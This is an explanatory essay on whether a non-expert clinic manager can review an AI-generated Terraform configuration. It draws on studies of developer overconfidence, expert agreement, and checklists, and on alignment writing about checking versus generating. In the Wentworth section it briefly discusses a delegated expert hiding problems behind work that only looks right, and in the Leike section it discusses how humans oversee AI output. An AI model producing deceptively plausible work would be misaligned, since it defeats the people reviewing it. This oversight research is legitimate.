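A reviewer who knows he might have missed a fault can still ask for help. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers know when their own work is insecure. They gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks in Java: open an encrypted connection to a server, and let a program count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox with the owner's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4o at the time, and the other without AI. The researchers told them in advance that they would assess the security of the solutions.

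None of the solutions the researchers analysed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They agreed in 62 of the 88 ratings and disagreed in 11.

This was a strict standard, because a single misuse made a solution count as insecure. The developers were also rating their own work, while the manager is rating a model's. He has less pride in the result but knows less about it.

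The flaws in the connection task resemble the problem of missing lines in Terraform. A secure program checks that a recognised authority vouches for the server's certificate and that the certificate belongs to the intended server. In this task, Java made the first check by default, and only three of the 44 developers turned it off. The second check needed extra code, and nobody added it. Omitting code was therefore safe for the first check but unsafe for the second, and nothing in the developers' code showed the difference.

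People often trace the worry about overconfidence to a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues. As Mousavi and colleagues summarise it, 47 students and professionals who used Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because Codex is long out of date and Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot had no significant effect on developers' assessments of their code's security. Most developers overestimated it with or without AI help.

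O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, provide some evidence on where such confidence comes from. They analysed 527 accounts by researchers, mostly at American universities, who had used AI to write code for their work. Each researcher described one task, explained how they decided the result was acceptable, and rated their confidence in that decision.

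People's confidence in their own assessment of the AI's output was almost unrelated to the number of different checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in doing the task without AI (0.30). Over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, while only 2 per cent mentioned asking another person to review it.

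The researchers were most confident when the result was a chart. One wrote that such work was "literally visually validated". The manager's trial of the clinic's site was the same kind of check, and probably felt just as conclusive. O'Brien and colleagues relied on people's own accounts and didn't check whether the code was correct, so we can't tell from their results how often the confidence was misplaced.

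### Experience and training

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a security course would make the manager a much better reviewer, although the study measured how securely people write code, not how well they review it. The researchers recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to build a small website with user accounts, paying attention to security. One group had no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version. Each working site received one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided.

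Developers who reported security experience averaged 1.95 points, and those who reported none averaged 2.20. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that security training makes people worse, but it does suggest that reported security experience is a poor guide to how secure someone's code is. This may be because "security experience" covered everything from a short course to a degree. Scores rose slightly with years of general programming experience, with a correlation of 0.2.

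Access to Gemini made no significant difference to the overall score. Insecure password storage was about half as common among developers who used Gemini, but more than 90 per cent of the sites in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, a flaw that doesn't affect how a site works for ordinary users. In this attack, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

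One developer trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure. The developer judged their own ability accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A manager who can't tell whether a configuration is safe has a reason to get help before typing "yes", but can easily assume that it is safe because they found nothing wrong.

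Jost et al. and Bappy et al. both studied professional programmers, so their results don't show that training would be useless to someone who has none. But they do make it unlikely that general experience is enough. The engineer who caught the profile flaw knew about that kind of flaw and thought to look for it.

### Whether experts agree

All of these studies treat expert judgement as the standard that other people fail to meet, but Shaw found some evidence that experts may not agree with each other. Three cloud-security practitioners independently scored a sample of the benchmark's deployment tasks on several criteria. Their agreement on how relevant each task was as a test of security had a kappa of 0.059.

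Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that people always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two engineers each label the same 200 configurations as safe or unsafe, and each labels half as unsafe. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 100, or 50 per cent. If they agree on 106, or 53 per cent, kappa is (0.53 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.06, roughly the panel's figure. Shaw used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to three or more people by counting agreement between pairs.

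Shaw concludes that experienced engineers disagree about whether a task poses a meaningful security decision, and that human evaluation of security is difficult. The result is weaker than it sounds because the practitioners rated how well short descriptions of tasks would test security, and never judged a configuration. That question is much vaguer than whether a database is open to the internet. Shaw seems to accept part of this objection, since the paper's suggestions for future work include a scoring guide that defines the ratings more clearly.

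The statistic may also exaggerate the disagreement. The scores ran from one to five, and Fleiss' kappa counts a four and a five as complete disagreement, just as it does a one and a five. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the scores are similar. If the two engineers in the example each called 180 of the 200 configurations unsafe, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement. They could agree on 83 per cent and still have a kappa of 0.06. Many of the benchmark's tasks are designed to involve a security decision, so the panel's scores may have been similar too. Shaw doesn't report the raw agreement or the sample size, though other percentages in the paper are consistent with 18 tasks or a multiple of 18.

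Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is specific. In the Java study, two reviewers checked every solution against a fixed list of misuses and agreed with a kappa of 0.97. They worked in the same laboratory, which may have raised their agreement, and agreement about a list doesn't show that the list is complete. Still, the contrast suggests that agreement on security relevance was low mostly because the question was vague.

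It doesn't explain everything. The same panel also rated whether the architecture in each task was coherent, and kappa there was only 0.210. That judgment is closer to the one needed for a design error like fault E, where the question is whether the parts make sense together. Experts may well disagree more about such questions than about individual settings, and more about how serious a flaw is than about whether it exists, but the ratings from Shaw's panel aren't enough to establish either. A manager who asks three engineers "Is this secure?" may get three different answers, but they should agree if he asks "Can someone without an account download the letters?"

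### Which of the five faults the manager would notice

The following predictions are untested inferences from these studies and the wording of the Terraform. They assume that the manager reads the whole file once, without a tool or a warning, after he has tried the site and it has worked well.

| Fault | Chance of noticing it unaided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D: no backups, no deletion protection | Fair | "Backup" next to a zero and "deletion protection" next to "false" are close to plain English |
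| A: database open to the internet | Low to fair | "Publicly accessible" is readable, but he may think that patients need it |
| C: letters readable by everyone | Low | He has to work out that `docs` holds the letters and that an asterisk means everyone |
| B: servers may do anything to every bucket | Very low | Nothing in `s3:*` looks alarming to someone who doesn't know the notation |
| E: bookings on a server's own disk | Almost none | Both resources look sensible, and the fault lies in the combination |

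The order is more reliable than the individual estimates. Only half of Virk and Liu's participants caught the single price when it appeared in ordinary paragraphs, although the text was in plain English and they knew there were mistakes to find. The manager therefore probably has less than a 50% chance of noticing even fault D. If the model had left out the lines about backups and deletion protection, fault D would drop to the bottom of the table with fault E.

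The manager should be much better at recognizing most of these faults once they are explained than at noticing them himself. If someone told him in plain words that strangers could download patients' letters, he would almost certainly understand the problem and refuse to launch the site. He would almost certainly do the same if told that a server failure would lose every booking. He might treat fault B as minor, because "the web server has too many permissions" sounds like a technical detail, unless the explanation mentioned that an intruder could delete the payroll archive.

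## The argument that a non-expert cannot judge a configuration

The clinic manager would probably notice more faults if he had more time, a warning that there were faults to find, or a reward for finding them. But there is a general argument that his approval would still be worthless, because a person without expertise can't judge a configuration at all. It combines ideas from writing on hiring programmers, handing research over to AI, and computer security:

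1. To approve a configuration is to hold that it contains no serious fault.
2. Holding this with good reason requires knowing which properties of the configuration matter.
3. A non-expert doesn't know which properties matter and can't tell who does.
4. Using the system doesn't reveal them, because an insecure system works like a secure one until somebody attacks it.

Therefore, a non-expert's approval carries no information about whether the configuration is safe.

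"No information" here means that the reviewer approves faulty configurations as often as sound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 generated configurations contain a serious fault. If the manager approves all 100 because every site works, 30 per cent of the approved configurations are faulty, the same share as before his review. If he rejects nine faulty ones and no sound ones, 21 of the 91 he approves are faulty, or about 23 per cent. His review would still be a poor safeguard, but his approval would carry some information.

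### Two sites that look the same

Suppose the clinic has two branches, each with its own booking site. The northern branch's configuration contains fault A, the open database. The southern branch's configuration is identical except that its database has no public address and accepts connections only from the web servers. Both sites have the same pages, load at the same speed and deliver the same letters. The manager uses both for a year and hears no complaints.

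He cannot tell from that year's events which site has the open database. Even a successful attack might not reveal it, because a thief who guessed the northern password in March and copied every patient's record would have left the originals in place, and the site would have run as usual.

Herley (2016) formalizes this difficulty in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* by defining a set Y of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. If the clinic discovers a break-in at the northern site, it knows that site is not in Y. But the clinic can never confirm that the southern site is in Y, however many years pass without a break-in, because one could happen tomorrow. Herley calls such a set untestable, meaning that nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. He mentions that he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which by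 his own reasoning doesn't prove the password secure.

He mainly criticizes security experts' advice, much of which has the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure". To refute such a claim, someone would have to produce a secure system that doesn't do X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. The list of recommended measures can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no observation can justify removing a measure from it.

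Herley's reasoning applies to experts as much as to the manager. An experienced cloud engineer can't observe that the southern site is secure either, so if this were enough to make an approval worthless, hers would be worthless too. Unlike the manager, she knows many of the ways such systems fail. The case against non-experts in particular therefore depends on the claims about knowledge in premises 2 and 3.

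### The client who can't choose an expert

The best-known source for premise 3 is *Great Hackers* (2004), an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. It uses "hacker" to mean a very good programmer, and claims that people who aren't hackers can't tell who the good ones are. Graham compares this to what he calls the design paradox, in which a company that wants beautiful products can't simply hire a great designer, because someone without taste can't recognise good work in a portfolio. He thinks awards and past jobs don't help, because they depend mostly on fashion and connections.

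Later in the essay, Graham admits that hackers can't recognise each other on meeting either. He thought one friend, whom he now considers a great hacker, was an idiot when they first met. He thinks the only way to judge a programmer is to work with them. In the hundred metres, by contrast, everyone knows after ten seconds who is fastest. So expertise isn't always enough to judge someone's ability, and in some fields it isn't necessary, because what matters is whether the result is easy to see.

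In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) takes up Graham's point. He works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and doubts that people can hand this problem over to an AI. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough about the subject to see that the request makes no sense.

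Wentworth describes several ways such a commission can go wrong. The expert may hide the problems and deliver something that merely looks right. Both sides may believe they have understood each other when they haven't. Or a well-meaning expert may ignore the client's confused instructions, do what seems best and get the client's preferences wrong. Fault C, the public bucket of letters, looks like this last case.

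In these examples the client also doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Wentworth concludes that repeated attempts can't solve the problem, because clients won't ask for corrections to failures they haven't noticed. The manager could ask the model for ten revisions of his site and still have an open database.

### Whether checking is easier than making

A common reply is that checking work is easier than doing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and reveals only the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

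Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. University at Buffalo's *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* uses the example of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Any combination of values that makes the formula true is a witness, and a computer can check it quickly. Finding one by trial and error can take 2ⁿ attempts for n variables, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

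A smaller class, P, contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. One informal version of the question, from Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether solving a mathematical problem is harder than checking someone else's solution.

Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this theory can't support a general claim about checking, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if P and NP differ, it follows only that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

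His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello". But no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

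This theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can check the clinic's configuration. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, and the manager has only one file. As readers of Wentworth's post pointed out, it is often obvious whether a particular program halts. If it has no loops and never calls itself, for example, it will halt. Most of the clinic's Terraform is simpler still, because it assigns values to settings. Whether the database's firewall contains `0.0.0.0/0` is a question that a text search can answer. (The script in fault E, which runs on every new server, is a real program. Somebody could write a script there whose behaviour was very hard to predict, but a reviewer could refuse to accept it.)

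A limited problem can still be hard, though. Aaronson gives the example of searching for a mathematical proof of at most a million symbols. The number of candidates is finite, so the search is possible in principle, but there are about 2 to the power of 1,000,000 of them, and the sun would go cold long before a computer could check more than a tiny fraction. The manager has only one configuration to check, but he may have to consider everything an attacker could try against it.

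The useful part of the theory for the manager is the idea of a witness, a single piece of evidence that establishes a claim. Somebody who claims that the northern site has a serious security flaw can point to the line with `0.0.0.0/0` and explain what a stranger could do. The claim that the southern site has no serious flaw has no such witness, because it covers every line and every possible attack. This loosely resembles the class co-NP, in which a "no" has a witness that a computer can check quickly, but nobody has a formal definition of a serious flaw in a booking site. Under premise 1, approving a configuration means claiming that it has no serious flaw, which no witness can establish.

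### What Wentworth and his critics disagree about

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces many of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to check solutions. Wentworth thinks Christiano regards checking as generally easy and therefore expects delegation to work. Wentworth himself thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed. He would gladly have paid to avoid many of these defects, but manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice.

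Several readers replied that Wentworth had misstated Christiano's position, which is that checking is easier than making, not that checking is easy. One pointed out that he can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. Another said that hidden flaws in a refrigerator would matter to him only if building a better one from scratch were easier than noticing them.

Both sides could be right without that helping the manager. He can't write Terraform at all, so checking it could be much easier than writing it and still be too hard for him. The water bottle is an easy case because its owner knows that it shouldn't leak and can see when it does. A better comparison would be whether the plastic releases something harmful into the water, which the owner might never think to ask and couldn't detect by drinking it.

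In the same discussion, Wentworth gives an example closer to the manager's position. He imagines paying a contractor for part of an app and receiving a large piece of C code. He wants to know whether it does what he needs and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which can prove that a program meets a precise specification, are supposed to answer both questions. But Wentworth expects that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a good security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, similarly lists whether code fulfils a specification among the things that take a lot of work to check, unlike whether it passes a specific test.

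The manager's task is therefore easier or harder depending on the question he has to answer, and each premise of the argument rests on an assumption about that question.

### Approving a site for limited use

Premise 1 sets a standard that experts can't meet either. Herley quotes a definition that requires a secure system to withstand all possible attacks, including ones its defender doesn't know about. Nobody could approve anything by that standard, and people who approve things normally accept some risk. In the debate about checking and making, Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His critic answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either.

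The manager could make the smaller claim that any faults in the site can do only limited harm for now. He might approve it for a month with invented patients and no real letters, so that strangers who got into the database would find nothing worth stealing.

However, the limit on the harm also depends on the configuration. Because of fault B, a trial with invented patients would still put the real payroll archive at risk. Unless the manager understood the role's permissions, he would not know this and would approve the trial believing it was harmless.

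He can get around this by using a cruder limit and running the trial in a new AWS account that holds nothing else of value. The asterisks in fault B then wouldn't expose anything important. He can know what he has put in the account without reading any Terraform. An intruder could still run up a bill but couldn't reach the clinic's existing files.

This works only until real patients use the site. A clinic can recover from losing a day of bookings, but it can't undo the exposure of a patient's letter. Wentworth argues that a single property can block delegation if it is both essential and hard to check. He has in mind AI systems whose failure would kill people. Much less is at stake in a booking site, but the manager has a similar problem with the confidentiality of real letters, because no exposure is small enough to be a harmless trial.

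### Using other people's knowledge

Premise 2 is plausible if it means that somebody has to know which properties matter, but much less so if that person has to be the reviewer. As readers of Wentworth's post on outsourcing pointed out, people successfully buy work they couldn't do themselves all the time. Wentworth replied that when this goes well, the work is usually standardised to some degree, so other experts can tell when it is bad even if the client can't. His example was medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work.

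The clinic's site is a fairly standard product, and AWS's own documentation warns against fault A. The manager doesn't have to discover for himself that an open database is dangerous if someone shows him that warning.

But a general warning can't cover what is specific to one clinic. Its author doesn't know that `docs` holds patients' letters or that the appointments are in a file on a server's own disk. Someone has to apply the general advice to this site, and the argument is that the manager can't.

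For some properties, though, the manager is the right person to supply the missing knowledge. He knows that only the patient and the staff should be able to read a letter, and he can say so without knowing what a bucket policy is. The problem with fault C is that nobody asked him. The client in Wentworth's comedy example wants something impossible, but the manager just left something out.

Expertise is still necessary, because somebody has to know what to ask. Wentworth argues that a better user interface could prevent many of a client's mistakes, but only if its designer understood the subject well enough to know which mistakes to prevent. Needing such a designer may defeat the purpose for an unusual research problem, but it is less of an obstacle for a common kind of website, since many clinics can use one expert's questions.

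The manager also has to decide which advice to follow. Herley argues that this is hard because recommended measures accumulate and evidence seldom shows which ones matter most. He cites a survey by Ion and colleagues in which 231 security experts differed greatly in how important they considered various pieces of advice for ordinary users. A successful attack that a list of measures didn't anticipate would show that the list was incomplete, but no one can show that a list is complete, even if no such attack has occurred.

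*Guarantees in Security* (2024) presents this as normal in a field that learns from its errors. It compares security claims to Karl Popper's view of scientific theories and Imre Lakatos's view of mathematical theorems, in which people improve them by finding counterexamples. On this view, an incomplete list can still be worth using because it records lessons from past failures. A manager who follows it has some protection against known mistakes but no assurance about others.

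### Recognising a fault that someone else finds

The main argument against premise 3 is that recognising a fault can be easier than finding one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) uses software bugs as an example. If a language model writes a whole code base, people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person can check that claim much more easily than they could have found the bug.

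Wentworth's critic made a similar point about security, writing that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem but usually quite easy to check a correct claim that it does. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. He based this on his own impression rather than an experiment.

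If the manager can't follow an explanation, he can ask for a demonstration. Suppose one adviser says the northern database is open to the internet and another says it isn't. The first adviser can take a laptop to a café and, while the manager watches, connect to the database and reach the password prompt. The manager can then see who was right, at least on this point, without assessing anyone's qualifications.

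A review of Wentworth's outsourcing post gives a more general reason to doubt premise 3. If people could never recognise a good idea they couldn't have produced themselves, someone who solved a hard problem would be no more likely to convince others than someone with a wrong answer. The reviewer doesn't think this is the case. Wentworth might reply that good ideas mostly convince other experts first, which doesn't help a manager who has no experts to ask.

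A more serious difficulty is that all these examples involve claims that a fault exists. An adviser who says that the southern site is fine has no fault to demonstrate. She may have looked carefully and found nothing, looked in the wrong places, or not looked at all. One reader of the exchange about security noticed that repeating the process doesn't solve this. Somebody can fix each problem an adviser reports and ask again, but when the reports stop, the manager still has to decide whether to believe that no problems are left.

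Leike acknowledges much of this. A person who can confirm every bug an assistant reports may still be left with bugs it missed. Knowing when to trust the assistant also becomes difficult as tasks get harder. Sometimes the evidence for a bug is a complicated test that itself needs checking. He also accepts that checking isn't always easier. In cryptography, for example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

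One of Leike's proposals could help the manager judge how much to trust an adviser who reports no faults. Somebody deliberately introduces a flaw into a piece of work and sees whether an evaluator finds it. Leike wants to use such tests to measure whether AI assistance helps people evaluate work, but the manager could use one on an adviser. If she received a copy of the configuration with fault A planted in it and reported that all was well, he would have good reason to ignore her opinion of the real one. If she found the fault, he would know that she can find faults like A, but he would know less about her ability to find faults like E. He would also need somebody competent to plant the fault, and Leike warns that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

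Premise 3 is therefore too strong. The manager can often tell who is right about a specific fault, even though he can't tell whether somebody who reports no faults has missed any.

### Testing the system or asking for a simpler one

Premise 4 is true of ordinary use, but the manager can also test the databases directly. The two branches' sites look identical through their web pages, but if someone tries to connect to each database from outside the clinic, only the northern one responds. The test takes a few minutes, he could watch a friend do it, and it shows the difference before a criminal finds it.

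But one test checks only one thing. The friend tried the databases because somebody had told them that databases shouldn't be open. If the southern site had a fault that neither of them had heard of, the site would still pass. Wentworth argues that checking is especially hard against an adversary, who can look for whatever case the checker overlooked. His critic agrees that this is the main source of the difficulty. An attacker can concentrate on any one weak point, so the defender has to protect them all.

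The manager can also refuse anything he can't check. In reply to the halting problem, Wentworth's critic said that if he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't understand, he would send it back. Plenty of programs obviously halt, and he only needs one. Similarly, another reader observed that many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to make sure that a given piece is harmless. They accept a much simpler format instead.

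The manager can do this with his request by removing features, which is often the only simplification that a non-expert can understand completely. He could have patients collect their letters at reception, so the site would need no bucket for letters and couldn't have fault C. He could pay for an existing booking service, so he would have no database of his own to expose, though he would have to trust the service.

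Asking the model for "a simpler version" is riskier. The model might move the same settings into a module, a package of Terraform code that another file can use in a few lines. The main file would be shorter, but the faults would be harder to find. Or the model might delete lines that look unnecessary. If it deleted the line that turns backups off, backups would stay off and the manager would lose his only clue that they were.

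To refuse what he can't check, the manager also has to notice that he can't check it. One of Wentworth's readers distinguished between work the reviewer is unsure about and work the reviewer wrongly believes is correct. A reviewer can reject the first kind or ask for an explanation, so it isn't very dangerous, but he will approve the second. The reader thought good reviewers rarely make that mistake. But Mousavi and colleagues found that even professional developers usually believed their insecure solutions were secure, so there is little reason to expect the mistake to be rare for the manager.

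### Which conclusion follows

The argument could support any of three conclusions: non-experts can't judge a configuration at all, they can judge it but only with great effort, or they can judge only the properties that somebody has named in advance.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the manager can't have good reason to believe that his configuration contains no serious fault, which is a weaker claim than that he can't judge it at all. His approval could still carry some information if he rejects faulty configurations slightly more often than sound ones, perhaps because he asks about the zero next to "backup". Premises 2 and 3 also aren't true as stated, since he can use other people's knowledge and can recognise many faults once someone shows them to him.

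Wentworth doesn't claim that non-experts are completely unable to judge either. He thinks the best remedy is a client with at least some understanding, and he expects a client who knows a little more to do better, even if still far from expert. This would make no sense if all non-experts were equally unable to judge. He also thinks outsourcing most alignment research has a real chance of succeeding, although he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

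It is more plausible that a non-expert can judge a configuration but that doing so can take a long time. Finding out whether the database is open takes minutes, while working out every permission in the configuration might take an engineer several days. A review can therefore be impractical even for someone with the necessary skill. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that human review of code used to work because people wrote code slowly enough for other people to keep up. AI systems now produce much more of it, and he considers human review of their work a dead end. His argument is about the amount of code, so it applies to experts as well as to the manager.

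But Herley's argument implies that no amount of money could buy the manager the assurance that premise 1 demands, although talk of cost suggests otherwise. If he hired ten engineers for a year, they could check more things, but they still couldn't observe that nobody will ever break into the site.

The argument gives the most support to the conclusion that judgement is limited to properties named in advance. Herley arrives at something close to this when he considers security as a list of goals. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the sets of systems that meet each goal. The systems that meet every goal are then:

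Y_g = X₁ ∩ X₂ ∩ … ∩ Xₙ

Y_g can be tested, unlike Y, the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes, because people can observe whether a system meets the goals. But they can't establish that meeting the goals will be enough to avoid bad outcomes, since an attacker may use a method that nobody thought of. Mathematical proofs of security don't remove this limit, because they start from assumptions about what an attacker can and can't do.

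For the manager, a lot depends on who can name the properties. The five faults differ in this respect:

| Fault | Property that rules it out | Who could name it |
|---|---|---|
| A: database open to the internet | Nobody outside the system can connect to the database | Anyone who knows the standard advice |
| B: servers may do anything to every bucket | The web servers can reach only the letters | Someone who knows how permissions work |
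| C: letters readable by everyone | Only the patient and the staff can open a letter | The manager |
| D: no backups, no deletion protection | The clinic can restore yesterday's data after a deletion | The manager, if someone asks what he could afford to lose |
| E: bookings on a server's own disk | Bookings survive the loss of any server | The manager, who already asked for a site that survives a server failure |

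The manager can name three of the five properties without knowing how the site works. For faults A and B he depends on someone with technical knowledge, but that person doesn't have to review his configuration. He only needs their general written advice that databases shouldn't be open and that servers shouldn't have more access than they use.

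## Checklists

The clinic manager could refuse an open database if someone told him to ask about it. A checklist gives him such questions in writing. Whoever wrote it chose the questions before seeing the file, so they don't depend on what the file mentions.

This matters most for omissions, such as a file that doesn't mention backups. To answer "How many days of backups does the database keep?", the manager has to look for a number. If he can't find one, he can ask the model or a friend. He doesn't need to know beforehand that the setting exists, because the author of the list knew to include it.

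### What a question demands of the reviewer

A reviewer can answer some questions from the file alone, such as whether a firewall rule contains `0.0.0.0/0`. Others depend on what the owner intends, such as who should be able to read the letters.

A reviewer cannot check an item such as "The web servers' permissions are appropriate" from the file alone, because it takes expert knowledge of what web servers need. Published lists contain many such items. The security checklist in Kubernetes' documentation includes "an appropriate selection of admission controllers", and its companion for developers opens with the advice to follow "the right security principles". One item for AWS, from Turbot's *aws-cisv6-0 v5.0.0 is now available*, a release note for compliance software, is to ensure that all data in S3 "has been discovered, classified, and secured when necessary". An engineer may find these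 items useful as reminders, but the manager can only guess whether they are met.

A checklist item that asks for a verdict can often be fixed by asking for a list instead. For example, the answer to "Which buckets can the web servers delete files from?" is a list of names. If the payroll archive is on the list, a manager can object without knowing how permissions work.

### The main published lists

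The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks, long lists of recommended settings for particular products. According to CIS, each recommendation includes a description, a rationale, its impact, an audit (how to prove that the setting is in place) and a remediation. Some recommendations can be checked automatically, and AWS (2025) offers 40 automated checks for version 5.0 of the benchmark for its cloud.

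K3s' *CIS 1.12 Self Assessment Guide* works through the Kubernetes benchmark for K3s, a compact version of Kubernetes. One of its items concerns anonymous requests, which reach the cluster without any proof of who sent them:

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | `--anonymous-auth` must be `false` |
| Reason | Someone without an account might otherwise get at the cluster's resources |
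| Test | Search the startup log for the setting and compare its value with `false` |
| Remedy | Delete any line that sets it to `true` |

Deleting the setting works in K3s because K3s turns anonymous requests off by default. Standard Kubernetes allows them by default, so the same deletion would leave them on. A non-expert who found this remedy through a web search could follow it exactly on standard Kubernetes and still allow anonymous requests.

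The K3s guide marks each checklist item as pass, not applicable, or warn. It uses "warn" for manual items that depend on how the operator uses the cluster, to leave them open rather than pass them. A checklist for non-experts needs a similar result for unanswered questions.

The Kubernetes Pod Security Standards are more compact. Each entry names a control, gives a short reason, and lists the fields it restricts and the values it allows. The entries also specify what a missing line means, so a reviewer doesn't have to know which omissions are safe. A manifest that doesn't mention `privileged` passes, because "undefined" is among the allowed values. But one that omits `allowPrivilegeEscalation`, which controls whether a program can gain more power than the one that started it, fails the Restricted level, because the only allowed value is `false`.

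The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), by the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is mostly prose for administrators of government systems, with a few short lists. Some of its recommendations include the default, such as "Enable audit logging (disabled by default)", so readers can see that a configuration that doesn't mention audit logging leaves it off. For others, such as "Set up strong authentication methods", readers have to judge for themselves which methods are strong.

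### Mistakes in the lists themselves

A month after the guide's first edition came out in August 2021, Smart (2021), in *NSA & CISA Kubernetes Security Guidance*, reviewed it for the security consultancy NCC Group. He thought administrators should generally follow it, but found that some of it was wrong, out of date or missing context. The edition of August 2022 fixed part of this:

| Criticism of the first edition | Edition of August 2022 |
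|---|---|
| It gave wrong port numbers for some components | Correct numbers |
| It relied on Pod Security Policies without mentioning that Kubernetes planned to remove them | Marks them as deprecated and recommends the replacement, but still prints a sample policy |
| It claimed that Kubernetes provides no authentication method by default | Lists several supported methods, but still says that none is on by default for people's accounts |
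| It recommended logging so much that the useful records would be hard to find | Still recommends this to organisations that can afford it, and lets others log less |

An experienced administrator might notice a wrong port number in a checklist, but a non-expert might firewall port 10251 to protect the scheduler, the component that decides where programs run, and leave its real port, 10259, open. Even a corrected checklist soon goes out of date. Kubernetes has since removed Pod Security Policies, so the sample policy in the 2022 edition is obsolete.

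Even lists from the same publisher can conflict. Kubernetes lets users reserve memory for a program (the request) and set a maximum (the limit). Kubernetes' security checklist says the limit should be equal to or lower than the request, while its checklist for developers says it should be equal or higher. Setting the two equal satisfies both, but a manager with only one list wouldn't learn that they disagree.

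### An experiment with 150 developers

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps reviewers find security flaws. They asked developers to review 160 lines of Java that let people register for a website. The code contained two flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

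The researchers randomly assigned developers to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told a second group to look for security problems and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a shorter one with seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws. Developers answered each question with yes, no or irrelevant, and the website warned them if they skipped any.

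| Group | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61 per cent, but 28 of 41 is 68.)

The instruction had a large effect. Braz and colleagues report that it made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds:

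odds = developers who found a flaw ÷ developers who did not

Of the 33 developers who did not receive the instruction, eight (24 per cent) found at least one flaw, which gives odds of 0.32. In the other three groups combined, 84 of 117 developers (72 per cent) found at least one, which gives odds of about 2.5. The share of developers who found a flaw was therefore three times as high with the instruction, and the odds were about eight times as high.

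Adding either checklist to the instruction made no statistically significant difference. The lists may still have helped, because with about 40 people in a group, a real increase of 15 percentage points in detection could easily have failed to reach significance. But the study provides no evidence that a checklist greatly improves a professional's review.

The participants were also developers reviewing application code, and 71 per cent had at least three years of professional experience. Telling them to think about security reminds them of things they already know, but the manager knows much less. Virk and Liu's business users knew that the analyses contained mistakes and still missed most of the flaws. A list could help him more than it helped the developers, because it would supply knowledge he lacks, or less, because he might not understand the questions.

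### Novices and AI-written code

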